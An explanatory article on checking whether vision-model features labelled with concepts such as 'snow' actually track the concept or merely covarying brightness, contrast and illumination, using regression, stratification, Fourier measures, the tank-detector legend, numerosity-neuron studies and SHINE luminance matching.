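# Testing whether a concept-labelled feature tracks the concept or covarying brightness and illumination

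## What a concept label claims, and how brightness can imitate it

A vision model is a neural network that takes an image as a grid of pixel values and turns it, layer by layer, into long lists of numbers called activations. It computes its output, such as the name of an object, from the last list. Researchers who want to understand the steps in between often label one of these numbers a "snow" or "face" feature because it is high for pictures that contain snow or faces. But such pictures usually have other things in common. Snow scenes tend to be bright, so a number that only rose with brightness would also be high for most of them. Looking at more snow pictures will not show whether the feature tracks snow or brightness.

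### Features and their labels

A feature is any part of the model whose activation is a single number for each image or image region. The simplest feature is one neuron. A feature can also be a direction in activation space, which is a fixed weighted sum of many neurons. Much recent work instead uses the units of a sparse autoencoder (SAE), because single neurons often respond to unrelated things. For example, *Methods for identifying emergent concepts in deep neural networks* (Räz, 2023) cites a neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

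An SAE is a network that represents another network's activations as a combination of a few entries from a large dictionary. *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models* (Stevens, Chao and colleagues, 2025) uses an SAE whose encoder turns a list of activations x into f(x) = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc), where ReLU replaces every negative value with zero. A decoder then reconstructs the activations as x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec. Training adjusts the weights W and offsets b to minimise ‖x − x̂‖² + λS(f(x)), where the first term is the reconstruction error, the second penalises unit activity, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The paper's dictionaries have 24,576 units, and the penalty keeps most of them at zero on any one image patch.

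The formula does not refer to concepts. Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) argue in *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that sparsity and a dictionary of nearly perpendicular directions may be necessary for units that people can understand, but are not sufficient. A unit for bright patches may lower the copying error as much as a unit for snow does.

Someone has to supply the feature's meaning by attaching a concept label, a word or phrase that serves as a claim about what the feature responds to. The claim also covers images that nobody has checked. For example, the label "snow" implies that the feature will be active on snow at dusk and inactive on white sand at noon.

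The quickest way to label a feature is to sort a collection of images by the feature's activation and look at the top few, but this can mislead. Stevens and colleagues searched DINOv2, a model that learned from images without text, for a feature that was active on pictures of Brazil, and found one. Its strongest images in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, showed lamps, so the label depended on which images they ranked. Top images also come from the extreme end of the activation scale, where a concept and its usual lighting are most likely to occur together.

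Annotated datasets make the comparison systematic. Network Dissection, a method that David Bau and colleagues published in 2017, overlays the region where a neuron is active on the region that annotators marked as, for example, "airplane", and divides the area of overlap by the total area the two regions cover. The concept with the highest score becomes the label. Räz applies an old objection from the philosophy of science, that the best hypothesis from a limited list may still be false because the true one may be missing. If the list has "snow" but no entry for "strongly lit ground", a feature that follows strongly lit ground may well be labelled "snow". Asking a person to look at the region does not fully solve the problem, because one region fits many descriptions. An airplane is also a shiny tube with horizontal bars, and the neuron may be responding to the tube.

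A language model can write the label instead. Chiaburu and colleagues cut each image into a grid and have a captioning model describe every cell. For each SAE unit, they select the ten images that activate it most. A language model receives the captions of five of these images, with the unit's activation in each cell on a scale from 0 to 10, and proposes what the cells with high values have in common. To test the proposal, a language model receives the captions of the other five top images and of five random ones, and predicts the unit's activation in each cell using only the proposal and the captions. The score is the correlation between predicted and actual values.

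A unit that follows brightness could score well on this test under the label "snow". The language model works from captions, and a caption such as "a snow-covered slope" doesn't say how much light is in the image. The random images will mostly show neither snow nor much glare, so "snow" predicts the high and low values about as well as "bright" would. The score measures whether a description predicts well enough on typical images. Other scores can't easily replace it, because the established measures of SAE interpretability that Chiaburu and colleagues compared did not correlate with one another or with this one.

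Some methods go further and generate new images to check a label. *Select, Hypothesize and Verify* (2026) treats the label as a hypothesis, feeds it to an image generator, and counts how often the neuron's activation on the resulting images passes a high threshold. In *LINE*, Zaigrajew, Piechota and colleagues (2026) repeat such a loop ten times, with a language model proposing a new concept each round. In one case the loop began with the label "pool table" and ended with "weightlifting", which activated the neuron more strongly. Their prompts to the generator vary the lighting, but each concept's score is the average activation over five images, which doesn't show whether the activation rose and fell with the light. Image generators also learn from ordinary photographs, so the snow they generate is likely to be as bright as the snow in those photographs.

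*A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN* (2026) confirms a neuron's label if the neuron is active on at least 80% of the images that a web search returns for that label. One neuron labelled "snowy_mountain" was active on 95% of these images, but also on 52.57% of images that did not belong to the label. A neuron that fired above a fixed level of brightness would give the same results if 95% of the snowy mountain images and about 53% of the others exceeded that level. The percentages are not evidence that this happened, but they do not rule it out.

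Probes are simple classifiers that researchers train to find a direction for a concept. *Probing the Probes* (2025) reports that probes trained without any examples of the target concept still reached an average accuracy of 74% over 148 concepts, compared with 81% for ordinary probes. They did so mainly because other properties of the images predicted whether the concept was present.

All these methods measure a feature's response to images in which the concept appears in its usual surroundings, so they yield only correlations. *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (Klotz, Dantas and colleagues, 2026) lists confounding, co-occurring objects and background cues as reasons why an SAE unit may match an annotated concept without encoding it. For one type of SAE on bird photographs, larger dictionaries matched the annotations better, but the matched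 units responded less reliably when an edit changed the attribute itself.

### Light, surface and pixel value

Brightness is a particularly awkward confound because a picture does not record the light and the surface separately. Illumination is the light falling on a scene, with its intensity, colour and direction. Reflectance is the share of that light which a surface sends back. Luminance is the amount of light that then reaches the camera from a point. For a matte surface, and leaving constants aside,

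luminance = reflectance × illumination.

A sheet of white paper with a reflectance of 0.9 under 100 units of light reflects 90 units. So does grey card with a reflectance of 0.3 under 300 units, and black paper with a reflectance of 0.05 in sunshine of 1,800 units. A camera reading of 90 is therefore not enough to identify which surface was measured. Measuring more pixels doesn't help, because each pixel adds one equation with two unknowns, reflectance and illumination.

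The camera's exposure is another unknown, and it scales all luminances in the picture up or down. Most image files also store values on a nonlinear curve. In the common sRGB format, a grey pixel halfway up the scale from 0 to 255 represents only about 22% of the maximum light. Approximating luminance requires undoing this curve ("linearising" the values) and then adding the colour channels as 0.2126 × red + 0.7152 × green + 0.0722 × blue. Brightness here means the average of the result over an image or region, and contrast means its standard deviation, which measures how widely the values spread around the average.

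Contrast, measured as the standard deviation of brightness, also changes with the light. Under 100 units of light, the two papers side by side reflect 90 and 5, with a mean of 47.5 and a standard deviation of 42.5. Under 200 units they reflect 180 and 10, so the mean and standard deviation both double, while the ratio between the papers stays at 18 to 1. A network could use such ratios to recover surface colour under changing light, an ability called colour constancy, but it could not do this from a single pixel value.

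### What else the feature could be following

A feature inside a network receives only pixels, so "following the concept" can only mean that its activation changes when a concept such as snow enters or leaves the picture, and holds steady when only the light changes. There are two simpler explanations for the activation. The feature may follow a low-level property of the image that a program can compute from the pixels without recognising anything, such as brightness, contrast, the mix of colours or the amount of fine detail. Or it may follow the illumination, for example through the hard shadows of a sunny day. People easily confuse brightness with illumination, but one can change without the other. Darkening a sunny photograph on a computer lowers its brightness but leaves the shadows where they were.

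| What the feature follows | Snow in dim light | White sand in strong sun | Snow in strong sun, photograph darkened afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| The concept "snow" | high | low | high |
| Brightness of the image | low | high | low |
| Strong sunlight | low | high | high |

The table assumes a fixed exposure and a feature that follows only one thing. Real features may well follow a combination of things, whose effects need not add up. Suppose a feature gives 10 on bright snow, 4 on dark snow, 3 on bright ground without snow and 1 on dark ground without snow. Snow adds 7 in bright pictures and 3 in dark ones. The difference of 4 is the interaction, the amount by which the effect of the concept depends on the brightness. "Snow" and "bright" would each be a fair label for part of what this feature does.

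Ordinary photographs rarely separate these explanations because the type of scene affects both snow and light. A mountain in winter makes both snow and strong light from an open sky likely, while a living room makes both unlikely. Snow and light each affect the pixels, which determine the activation. Across a collection, snow and brightness vary together even if the feature responds to only one of them. Brightness is then a confound because it varies with the concept in the test images and could explain the response by itself.

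A concept can also affect brightness directly. Snow reflects most of the light that reaches it, so adding snow to a scene brightens the picture whatever the weather. Brightness is therefore part of what snow looks like. An experiment that removes every difference in brightness also removes some of the evidence that a person or network could use to recognise snow, so a weaker response afterwards does not prove that the label was wrong.

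### The tank detector

The best-known example of a network learning lighting instead of the intended concept is folklore. In the usual version, the US Army wants a neural network to find tanks hidden among trees. Researchers train it on photographs of woods with and without tanks, and it correctly sorts even the photographs they held out of training. Then it fails on a new set. Somebody notices that all the tanks were photographed on sunny days and all the empty woods on cloudy ones, so the network had learned to tell sunny days from cloudy days instead of detecting tanks.

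In *Detecting Tanks* (2015), Jeff Kaufman could trace the story no further back than a 1992 article by Hubert and Stuart Dreyfus, which already calls it a "legend" and cites no source. A book by Hubert Dreyfus from the same year tells it in almost the same words but omits the word "legend". *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* collects the known versions, which disagree about nearly everything, including the decade, the place, whether the tanks were American, Soviet or plywood, and whether the sunny photos showed the tanks or the empty woods. Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, told a version in Web of Stories' *Embarrassing mistakes in perceptron research* (2011) in which two rolls of film had been developed differently, and he gave neither a date nor an institution. The AI Incident Database has an entry for the story, *Image Classification of Battle Tanks*, whose listed report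 is the essay that debunks it.

The most likely source of the tank story is a remark by the computer scientist Edward Fredkin. In a 2013 email, included in the online discussion *machine learning and unintended consequences*, Fredkin recalled a meeting in Los Angeles about half a century earlier, where a speaker showed how a network could learn to detect tanks. Fredkin stood up and said that the picture with the tanks was obviously taken on a sunny day and the other on a cloudy day. He suggested that the network might only have learned "the difference between a bright picture and a dim picture". The email relies on his memory of the meeting and mentions no test of his suggestion.

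In 1964, Laveen Kanal and N. C. Randall published a system for finding tanks in aerial photographs. Kanal later wrote that it worked well enough for the Army to classify the final reports. Neither account mentions a failure. An earlier report from the same group describes a processing step that compares neighbouring points and discards absolute brightness. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* proposes that Fredkin had heard about this group's work, and that others repeated his question as if it were a fact. This is plausible, but Fredkin remembered a "random net" that learned by training, whereas Kanal described weights that the group had estimated with statistical methods instead of iterative training.

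The story is also an unclear illustration, because the people who tell it disagree about what the network learned. In Minsky's version, the network measured the total light in the print, a low-level property that a darkroom accident could change whatever the weather. In the Dreyfus version, it learned to tell woods with shadows from woods without them, which is closer to detecting illumination. Darkening the prints would test Minsky's explanation, but testing the Dreyfus explanation would require photographs of tanks under cloud.

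The essay quotes the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich on a case of the same kind. His group trained a classifier on photographs of 54 classes of insects in alcohol. Student workers had photographed one box, and so one class, at a time, and the bubbles in the alcohol differed from day to day. A map of the image regions that mattered to the classifier showed that it was using the bubbles rather than the insects. Photographing one class at a time had made the bubbles correlate with the class, much as scene type makes snow correlate with light.

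The essay argues that a modern classifier would be unlikely to rely on average brightness. Developers commonly standardise pixel values and randomly brighten or darken training images, and large collections mix pictures from many cameras and places. This is a good argument about the model's final answer, but a much weaker one about a single feature inside the model. A network can give the same answer for a bright tank and a dark one while some of its features vary with the light, and later layers may need those features to cancel out the light's effect.

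## Statistical checks on existing images

The easiest test for a confound uses existing images. Researchers usually already have the activations and concept annotations from the labelling step, so they only need to measure each image's brightness and check whether it predicts the activation as well as the concept label does. If the collection contains hardly any dark snow or bright ground without snow, this test can't easily distinguish a snow feature from a brightness feature, because both would produce nearly the same activations.

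### Measuring the images

The first step is to compute each image's brightness and contrast from the linearised pixel values. For colour, the averages of the red, green and blue channels may be enough. A histogram, which counts the pixels in each colour range, gives more detail.

Measuring how much fine and coarse detail an image has takes a Fourier transform, which rewrites the image as a sum of striped wave patterns. For an image of W by H pixels with luminance I(x, y),

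F(u, v) = Σ I(x, y) · e^(−2πi(ux/W + vy/H)),

where the sum runs over all pixels, and u and v count how often the stripes repeat across the width and the height. The absolute value |F(u, v)| is the strength of that pattern. Low values of u and v correspond to broad light and dark areas, and high values to fine texture. F(0, 0) has no stripes at all and is simply the brightness multiplied by the number of pixels, so researchers leave it out when they want to measure detail separately.

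These measurements should cover the part of the image that the feature responds to, because a photograph's overall brightness poorly predicts the brightness of one patch in it. The researcher also has to measure patches where the feature is inactive, to compare them with the active ones.

The second step is to predict the activation a from the label alone, from the image statistics alone, and from both together. The usual score is the share of variance explained,

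R² = 1 − Σ(a − â)² / Σ(a − ā)²,

where â is the predicted activation and ā the average. It is best to fit the predictor on some of the images and compute R² on the rest, which is called cross-validation. A colour histogram with dozens of entries can match accidental patterns in the images used for fitting, while a yes-or-no label has much less room to do so.

### Splitting up the response of a snow feature

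Suppose a collection has 1,000 photographs of snow and 1,000 without it. Of the snow photographs 90% are bright, and of the others 20%. A feature labelled "snow" has these average activations:

| | Bright | Dark |
|---|---|---|
| Snow | 0.80 (900 photographs) | 0.30 (100 photographs) |
| No snow | 0.60 (200 photographs) | 0.10 (800 photographs) |

The average is 0.9 × 0.80 + 0.1 × 0.30 = 0.75 over all snow photographs and 0.2 × 0.60 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.20 over the others. The raw difference of 0.55 looks like strong support for the label.

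Regression with both predictors splits this difference. Let C be 1 for snow and 0 otherwise, and let B be 1 for a bright photograph and 0 for a dark one. The model is

a = β₀ + β_C·C + β_B·B + error,

and least squares gives β₀ = 0.10, β_C = 0.20 and β_B = 0.50. Snow adds 0.20 at either level of brightness. Brightness adds 0.50, but only 70 percentage points more of the snow photographs are bright, so it contributes 0.50 × 0.70 = 0.35 to the raw difference. The concept supplies 0.20 of the 0.55 and brightness the other 0.35.

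The raw difference would change with a different collection even if the feature stayed the same. If half the photographs in each group were bright, the difference would be 0.20. If only 20% of the snow photographs and 90% of the others were bright, the feature would average 0.40 on the snow photographs and 0.55 on the others, so it would seem to respond more strongly to pictures without snow. The regression gives 0.20 for snow in all three collections.

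Stratification reaches the same result without fitting a model. The researcher sorts the images into bands of similar brightness, compares snow with no snow inside each band, and averages the differences:

Δ = Σ_k w_k (ā_snow,k − ā_other,k),

where w_k is the share of all images in band k. Here the difference is 0.80 − 0.60 = 0.20 in the bright band and 0.30 − 0.10 = 0.20 in the dark one. Real brightness is a continuous scale, so snow photographs may still be a little brighter than the others within a band. Narrower bands reduce this problem but leave fewer photographs in each.

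Looking at the bands separately also shows whether the effect of snow depends on brightness. For the earlier feature whose snow effect was 7 in bright pictures and 3 in dark ones, the regression above would give a single effect of about 5.6 with the present mix of photographs. Adding a term β_CB·C·B to the regression estimates this interaction.

Partial correlation answers a slightly different question, namely how closely the activation and the concept vary together after removing what brightness predicts about each. It combines the three ordinary correlations r:

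r_aC·B = (r_aC − r_aB·r_CB) / √((1 − r_aB²)(1 − r_CB²)).

If single activations scatter around the averages in the table with a standard deviation of 0.2, the activation correlates at 0.72 with snow and 0.83 with brightness, and snow and brightness correlate at 0.70. The partial correlation with activation is 0.33 for snow, controlling for brightness, and 0.66 for brightness, controlling for snow. These figures don't measure effect size, because without any scatter both would be 1, even though brightness would still add two and a half times as much to the activation as snow. The label alone explains 51% of the variance in activation, brightness alone 69%, and the two together 73%, so the label adds little once brightness is known.

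### When the arithmetic cannot separate them

The more closely snow and brightness go together, the less certain the split becomes. The variance of the estimated snow effect is approximately

σ² / (n · Var(C) · (1 − r_CB²)),

with σ the scatter and n the number of images. At the correlation of 0.70 in the example, a researcher needs about twice as many photographs as with unrelated predictors. At 0.95 it takes about ten times as many.

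At a correlation of 1 the formula divides by zero. If every snow photograph is bright and every other photograph is dark, C and B are the same column of numbers. The averages are 0.80 for the snow photographs and 0.10 for the others, so β_C + β_B must equal 0.70, but the data don't determine how that total divides between the two effects. Values of 0.20 and 0.50 fit perfectly, as do 0.70 and 0, or 0 and 0.70. Adding more photographs of the same two kinds would not separate the effects.

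The situation is slightly better if every snow photograph is bright but some of the others are too, because the researcher can compare 0.80 with 0.60 among the bright photographs. But the data include no dark snow, so they can't show how the feature responds to it. A regression that adds the effects of snow and brightness will still predict 0.30 there, even if the feature doesn't respond to dark snow at all.

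The same difficulty occurs in models with correlated concepts. Heidemann, Monnet and Roscher (2023), in *Concept Correlation and Its Effects on Concept-Based Models*, studied networks trained to report which of a list of concepts are present in an image. For each pair of concepts, they compared accuracy on images where both were present or both absent with accuracy on images where only one was present. On bird photographs, accuracy on images with only one of the two concepts fell as the correlation between the concepts rose. For traffic signs, only 18 of 903 pairs had enough images of each kind to make the comparison.

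They also rendered scenes of simple 3D shapes, where they could set the correlation. When a torus (a ring) and an icosphere (a ball built from triangles) always appeared together in training, the network recognised the torus with 99.5% accuracy and the icosphere with 43.1% accuracy in scenes where the two were independent. It had apparently learned to detect one shape and report the other along with it. With the full training set, accuracy for the icosphere held up until the correlation reached about 0.9, so even a few images that break the pattern can be valuable.

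Their check can also identify the wrong concept as the one the network relies on. For the digits 1 and 2 on traffic signs, accuracy was lower for "2" when only one of the digits was present, which suggests that the network was using the 1 to detect the 2. But erasing the 1 from a few images barely changed either prediction, while erasing the 2 changed both. Heidemann and colleagues suspect that other correlated features were involved, which can't be detected by comparing only two concepts at a time.

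### A badly measured confound

Adjusting for brightness works only as well as the brightness measurement. Suppose a feature ignores snow and averages 0.60 on bright photographs and 0.10 on dark ones. With the same mix of photographs as before, the raw difference between snow and no snow is 0.35, all of it due to brightness. If the measurement puts a random 20% of the photographs in the wrong band, perhaps because the researcher measured the whole image while the feature responds to one corner, comparing photographs within each band removes only part of that difference.

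The band marked "bright" now contains 740 snow photographs, of which 20 are actually dark, and 320 others, of which 160 are actually dark. The feature averages 0.59 on the snow photographs and 0.35 on the others. In the band marked "dark", the averages are 0.45 and 0.13. Stratification therefore gives an estimated snow effect of about 0.27, although the true effect is zero. The adjustment has removed less than a quarter of the confounding. More photographs make this worse in one respect, because they shrink the margin of error around the wrong estimate.

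If brightness is measured inaccurately, the concept label picks up the part of its effect that the measurement misses, because the label is also a clue to brightness. For example, if a snow photograph is measured as dark, the measurement is probably wrong. The label can also absorb part of the misfit if the researcher fits a straight line when the activation rises only above a certain brightness. Errors in the concept annotations have the opposite effect, shifting some of the concept's effect to brightness.

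If the brightness measure is crude, a concept effect that remains after adjusting for brightness is weak evidence that the feature tracks the concept. The evidence is stronger if the effect stays about the same when the researcher measures brightness in several reasonable ways. If the effect shrinks each time the measure improves, it would probably shrink further with a perfect measure.

### The choice of images

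Researchers explain a model using a set of annotated images called a probe dataset, which they often choose because it has the annotations they need. Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2023) tested how much this choice matters in *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*. They used Network Dissection to label 123 neurons in a scene-recognition network twice, once with images from the ADE20k dataset and once with images from Pascal. The two labels were very different for 60 of the neurons. For example, neuron 239 was labelled "pool-table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal.

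Neurons that respond to two unrelated things do not seem to be the main reason that labels differed between datasets. Such a neuron could receive both labels, but each neuron's score for the other dataset's label was usually below the threshold that Network Dissection uses for a match.

The same team then trained probes for 32 concepts on each dataset. A probe's direction is called a concept activation vector, and the cosine of the angle between two such vectors measures their similarity. It is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The two vectors for the same concept had an average cosine of only about 0.08, although most of the probes recognised their concept well in their own dataset. Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that differences between the datasets are responsible, and note that dogs appear in 12.0% of Pascal images but only 0.5% of ADE20k images. Their other example,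 chairs, is less convincing because the shares are closer, at 13.5% and 16.7%. They did not measure brightness, so it is unclear whether lighting contributed.

The choice of images without the concept matters as much as the choice of images with it. A probe learns a vector v and an offset b so that a·v + b is positive for activations a from images with the concept and negative for activations from the rest. The vector will reflect whatever separates the two groups. For "snow", brightness helps to separate the groups if the negative examples are random photographs, but much less if they are all photographs of white sand at noon.

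In *Explaining Explainability*, Nicolson, Schut and colleagues (2024) tested concept probes on a network that detects melanoma, a skin cancer, changing only the negative examples used to train the probes. The concepts were signs that dermatologists look for, such as regular or irregular blood vessels. Probe accuracy was only 50–65% with random skin images as negatives, and rose to 60–75% with images that experts had marked as lacking the sign. But with the expert-marked negatives, the vectors for opposite concepts, such as regular and irregular vessels, were often more similar to each other than to any other vector. This was probably because they shared the same negative examples, so both partly captured how other images differed from those negatives. The pattern disappeared with random negatives. The team concluded that neither set of vectors could be used to explain the model.

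Probes for dark corners and other photographic artefacts reached 80–90% accuracy in the same network. A simple visual property may well be easier to detect than the medical concept it accompanies, so high probe accuracy is a poor reason to prefer one explanation over another.

Nicolson and colleagues also trained networks on artificial images in which they controlled how often red and triangles occurred together. When all combinations were equally likely, the vectors for "red" and "triangle" showed no positive association. When only triangles could be red, the vectors became slightly similar. When red and triangles always appeared together, the vectors were almost as similar as two vectors for the same concept. In the case where only triangles could be red, a standard test of influence suggested that red made the network more likely to report striped triangles. This was probably false, because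 the network recognised every striped triangle in the test set, whatever its colour. The test probably gave this result because the "red" vector pointed partly towards triangles.

### Neurons for number

Research on the sense of number shows how much a conclusion depends on which low-level properties the researcher thinks to test. Some brain cells and network units respond to the number of objects in a picture, which seems an abstract concept. Experimenters have long varied the size and spacing of the dots they show to rule out simpler explanations for this response.

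Paul, van Ackooij and colleagues (2022), in *Numerosity tuning in human association cortices and local image contrast representations*, scanned the brains of 11 people as they looked at displays of one to seven dots, with twenty dots as a baseline. Some displays kept the total area of the dots, and so the brightness, constant. Others kept dot size or total edge length constant, or packed the dots tightly together. The response in the early visual areas at the back of the brain rose with the number of dots in every type of display.

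The team then compared number with about a dozen other quantities, including the area and edge length of the dots, the area they spread over, their density and the contrast of the display. They tried each quantity on both a linear and a logarithmic scale and kept whichever fitted better. They also tested models of brain regions that respond to light or edges at particular positions. The logarithm of number predicted the early responses better than any of these quantities or models. If the team had stopped here, they would have concluded that these areas respond to number.

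Aggregate Fourier power, the total strength of the wave patterns in the display, also outperformed it. Paul and colleagues set the background to 0 and the dots to 1, took the Fourier transform, and added up the absolute values over all orientations, from the broadest stripes to the first sharp drop in the spectrum. Larger dots concentrate this power in a narrower range of coarser patterns but make each of those patterns stronger. These changes cancel, so dot size hardly affects the total. The total grows roughly as the number of dots raised to 0.47, so seven dots have about two and a half times the power of one.

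The logarithm of this Fourier power predicted the early visual responses better than the logarithm of number, but the median difference in variance explained was only 0.0054. Further along, in the association cortex, many sites are tuned to number, meaning that they respond most to a particular number of dots. There, number predicted the responses better than Fourier power, by a median of 0.0104. Both differences were statistically reliable across all displays combined, but neither was reliable in the densely packed displays alone.

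Such small gaps are expected, because if the power law held exactly, the two logarithms would be proportional and no regression could tell them apart. The comparison therefore depends on small departures from that law. It used cross-validation, fitting each model on half of the scans and testing it on the other half, so the advantage is unlikely to come from extra flexibility. *Numerosity adaptation suppresses early visual responses* (Zhang, Hendrikx and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by the same group, again found that number fitted slightly less well than Fourier power in early visual areas. Its main finding, that seeing twenty dots beforehand weakens these responses, was much the same with either quantity.

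The result may also depend on how the power is added up. *Archerfish number discrimination*, a study of fish choosing between groups of dots, reports a similar check in which total power was higher for the smaller group when all dots had the same radius, and higher for the larger group when total edge length was equal. Paul and colleagues add up the power only to a point in the spectrum that shifts with dot size, and they acknowledge that the visual system is unlikely to find this point the way their program does.

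A more direct test would make the dots paler, which lowers their Fourier power in proportion to the contrast but leaves their number the same. The team did not do this in the scanner, but they expect paler dots to produce weaker responses in early visual areas, because earlier research has shown that those areas respond to contrast.

They also looked at artificial networks without running any, using 16 response curves from the figures of two published studies, eight from each. One study used a network that had learned to encode images efficiently, and the other used an untrained network. *Number-selective units can spontaneously arise in untrained deep neural networks* (Jang, Kim and colleagues, 2020) describes the second approach, in which they shuffled the filter weights of a well-known image classifier and still found units tuned to number. All 16 curves rise with number, but they correlated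 more closely with Fourier power than with the logarithm of number.

The reanalysis is weaker evidence than the brain scans. Its Fourier values came from the team's own displays, not the images the networks had seen. A simple quadratic curve, which involves no Fourier transform, fitted the responses about as well. The responses level off as Fourier power does, but many other quantities could level off similarly.

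### Number-selective units and sample size

A separate dispute concerns units that seem tuned to particular numbers. In 2019, Nasr, Viswanathan and Nieder reported finding such units in a network trained only to recognise objects. They showed it 336 images of dots, seven for each combination of 16 numbers and three styles. The styles differed in how the dots' size, spacing and shape varied. A unit counted as number-selective if its activation differed significantly between numbers (p < 0.01) and neither style nor the interaction of style and number had a significant effect. In the last convolutional layer, 3,601 of 37,632 units (9.6%) met these criteria.

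In *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang and Wu (2020) repeated the analysis with more images. With 20 images per combination, only about 2% of units passed the test for number selectivity, and with 80 none did. In an untrained network with random weights, 12.8% passed with the original number of images, and that share also fell rapidly as they added more. They concluded that the number-selective units were a product of the small sample.

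The shrinking share of number-selective units is good evidence that hardly any unit was unaffected by how the dots looked. It does not show that number had no effect, or that it mattered less than style. To count as number-selective, a unit must show a significant effect of number and no significant effect of style. At a threshold of 0.01, about 1% of units with no response to number should pass the number test by chance, however many images there are. The share could therefore fall to zero only if nearly all units failed the style test, and a large sample detects weak effects of dot size or spacing that a small one easily misses. Establishing that number had no effect, or a smaller one than style, would require effect sizes, which a referee requested in the published NeurIPS reviews of *On Numerosity of Deep Neural Networks* (2020).

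Units can meet the criterion even with many images. Zhang and Wu also trained a network to classify the number of dots, and about 60% of its units still passed with 100 images per combination. But this network had been trained on the same three styles, so it could learn to ignore the differences between them. When Zhang and Wu widened the range of dot sizes by half, its accuracy fell from 95.6% to 64.2%.

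The dispute has continued. *Spontaneous representation of numerosity zero in a deep neural network*, a later paper from the original group, again reports that 9.3% of units were selective, now for numbers from 0 to 30. In *CNNs Generalize Numerosity Across Naturalistic Stimuli Without Single-Unit Selectivity*, Brandes, Groot and Alhama (2025) tested networks on 16,000 computer-generated images of everyday objects, using a criterion like the original one. In a network trained on object recognition, 0.39% of units passed. Only 0.05% passed in a network trained on number, although it classified number far better.

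A network can therefore use number while almost none of its units meet the criterion. Brandes and colleagues think such a network represents number in the combined activity of many units, each of which also varies with other things. They cite *Trained deep neural network models of the ventral visual pathway encode numerosity* (Chapalain, Thirion and Eger, 2024), which replaced dots with photorealistic scenes. Units that had seemed number-selective on dots predicted the number of objects in these scenes no better than chance, and leaving them out made the number easier to read from the rest of the network.

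## Test images matched for luminance and contrast

If a collection contains hardly any dark snow, a researcher can make some by altering the photographs before feeding them to the model. Matching gives the pictures with and without the concept the same brightness and contrast, and sometimes the same amount of fine detail. A feature that tracked only one of the matched properties would then respond equally to both groups. If it still responds more to the pictures with snow, it must be tracking something else in them, though not necessarily the snow.

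### Equating brightness and contrast

Vision scientists often match images with SHINE, a set of programs that Verena Willenbockel and colleagues published in 2010. SHINE works only on greyscale images, but Dal Ben (2023) extended it to colour images and video in *SHINE_color*.

The simplest operation shifts and stretches the grey values L of each image until all images have the same mean and standard deviation:

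L′ = m* + (L − m) · s*/s,

where m and s are the image's own mean and standard deviation, and m* and s* are the targets. Suppose a snow picture has only four pixels, with grey values of 200, 240, 180 and 220 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and a forest picture has 20, 100, 60 and 40. Scaling both to a mean of 132.5 and a standard deviation of 26 equates their brightness and contrast on this scale. But the brightest pixel is now 167 in the snow picture and 172 in the forest, so a feature that responds only to very bright pixels could still tell them apart. Scaling can also push some values below 0 or above 255. The program then has to cut them off, which shifts the mean and the contrast away from their targets.

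Exact histogram matching removes the remaining difference in grey values. The program sorts the pixels of each image from darkest to brightest, which gives 180, 200, 220, 240 for the snow and 20, 40, 60, 100 for the forest. It averages the two lists rank by rank to get 100, 120, 140 and 170. Each image's darkest pixel then becomes 100, its second darkest 120, and so on:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 |
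|---|---|---|---|---|
| Snow, original | 200 | 240 | 180 | 220 |
| Forest, original | 20 | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Snow, matched | 120 | 170 | 100 | 140 |
| Forest, matched | 100 | 170 | 140 | 120 |

Both pictures now contain the same four values in a different order. Real photographs have many pixels with identical values, so the program also needs a rule for ranking tied pixels, such as comparing the pixels around them.

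Histogram matching also equates luminance, because two images with identical full sets of grey values have identical sets of luminances. Matching only the mean grey value can leave a difference in mean luminance, since grey values are not proportional to luminance.

### Equating fine and coarse detail

The matched snow and forest may still differ in texture. Each striped pattern in an image's Fourier transform has a phase φ(u, v), which sets where its stripes lie, as well as its strength, or amplitude, |F(u, v)|. To equate the amplitudes, the program averages them over all images and combines the average A(u, v) with each image's own phases:

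F′(u, v) = A(u, v) · e^(iφ(u, v)).

Transforming F′ back gives the new image, which remains recognisable because the phases determine where the edges are. SHINE can match every amplitude separately or only the average over all orientations at each spatial frequency. The second option matches the amount of fine and coarse detail, but one image may still have mostly vertical edges and another mostly horizontal ones.

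Matching every amplitude also equates the mean and the contrast, because the mean depends only on F(0, 0) and the variance is proportional to the sum of all the other squared amplitudes. Clipping values to the permitted range can then disturb these matches. The histograms can still differ, and matching them afterwards changes the amplitudes again, so a researcher who wants both has to alternate the two operations or accept that one match is only approximate.

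### What stays unmatched

| Operation | Equal afterwards | Can still differ |
|---|---|---|
| Mean and contrast scaling | mean and standard deviation | share of very bright or dark pixels, texture, layout, colour |
| Exact histogram matching | every statistic that ignores position | texture, layout, colour |
| Amplitude matching | mean, standard deviation, strength of each striped pattern | share of very bright or dark pixels, layout, colour |

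None of the three operations equates where the light and dark areas are. Suppose the feature responds only to the first two pixels of the four-pixel pictures. Their average was 220 in the snow and 60 in the forest, and histogram matching only narrows the gap, to 145 and 135. Contrast within a small region can also still differ, as can the brightness of an object against its background. For example, a white cup on a black table and a black cup on a white table can have identical histograms. SHINE has a function that separates the foreground from the background, so a researcher can match each separately.

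For colour images, SHINE_color can apply each operation to the red, green and blue channels in turn, or convert the image to a format that stores lightness in its own channel and change only that channel. Dal Ben recommends changing only lightness when matching brightness or histograms, because this preserves hue and saturation, and using the red, green and blue channels when matching Fourier amplitudes.

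Of the two format options, CIELab suits a test of brightness better than HSV because its lightness channel rises with luminance. HSV uses the largest of the red, green and blue values as its lightness channel, so pure blue and white have the same HSV value, although blue has only about 7% of the luminance of white. Two sets of images with the same HSV histogram can therefore differ considerably in luminance.

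A model usually resizes and crops its input, which can undo part of the match. Brightness and contrast are therefore best remeasured on the pixel values that enter the network.

### What matching costs

Heavily matched pictures look strange. Fresh snow has little fine texture, so giving a snow image the average amplitudes of snow and forest images adds a faint grain throughout. Models learn mostly from ordinary photographs, and a feature may respond weakly to grey, grainy snow simply because nothing in the training data looked like it.

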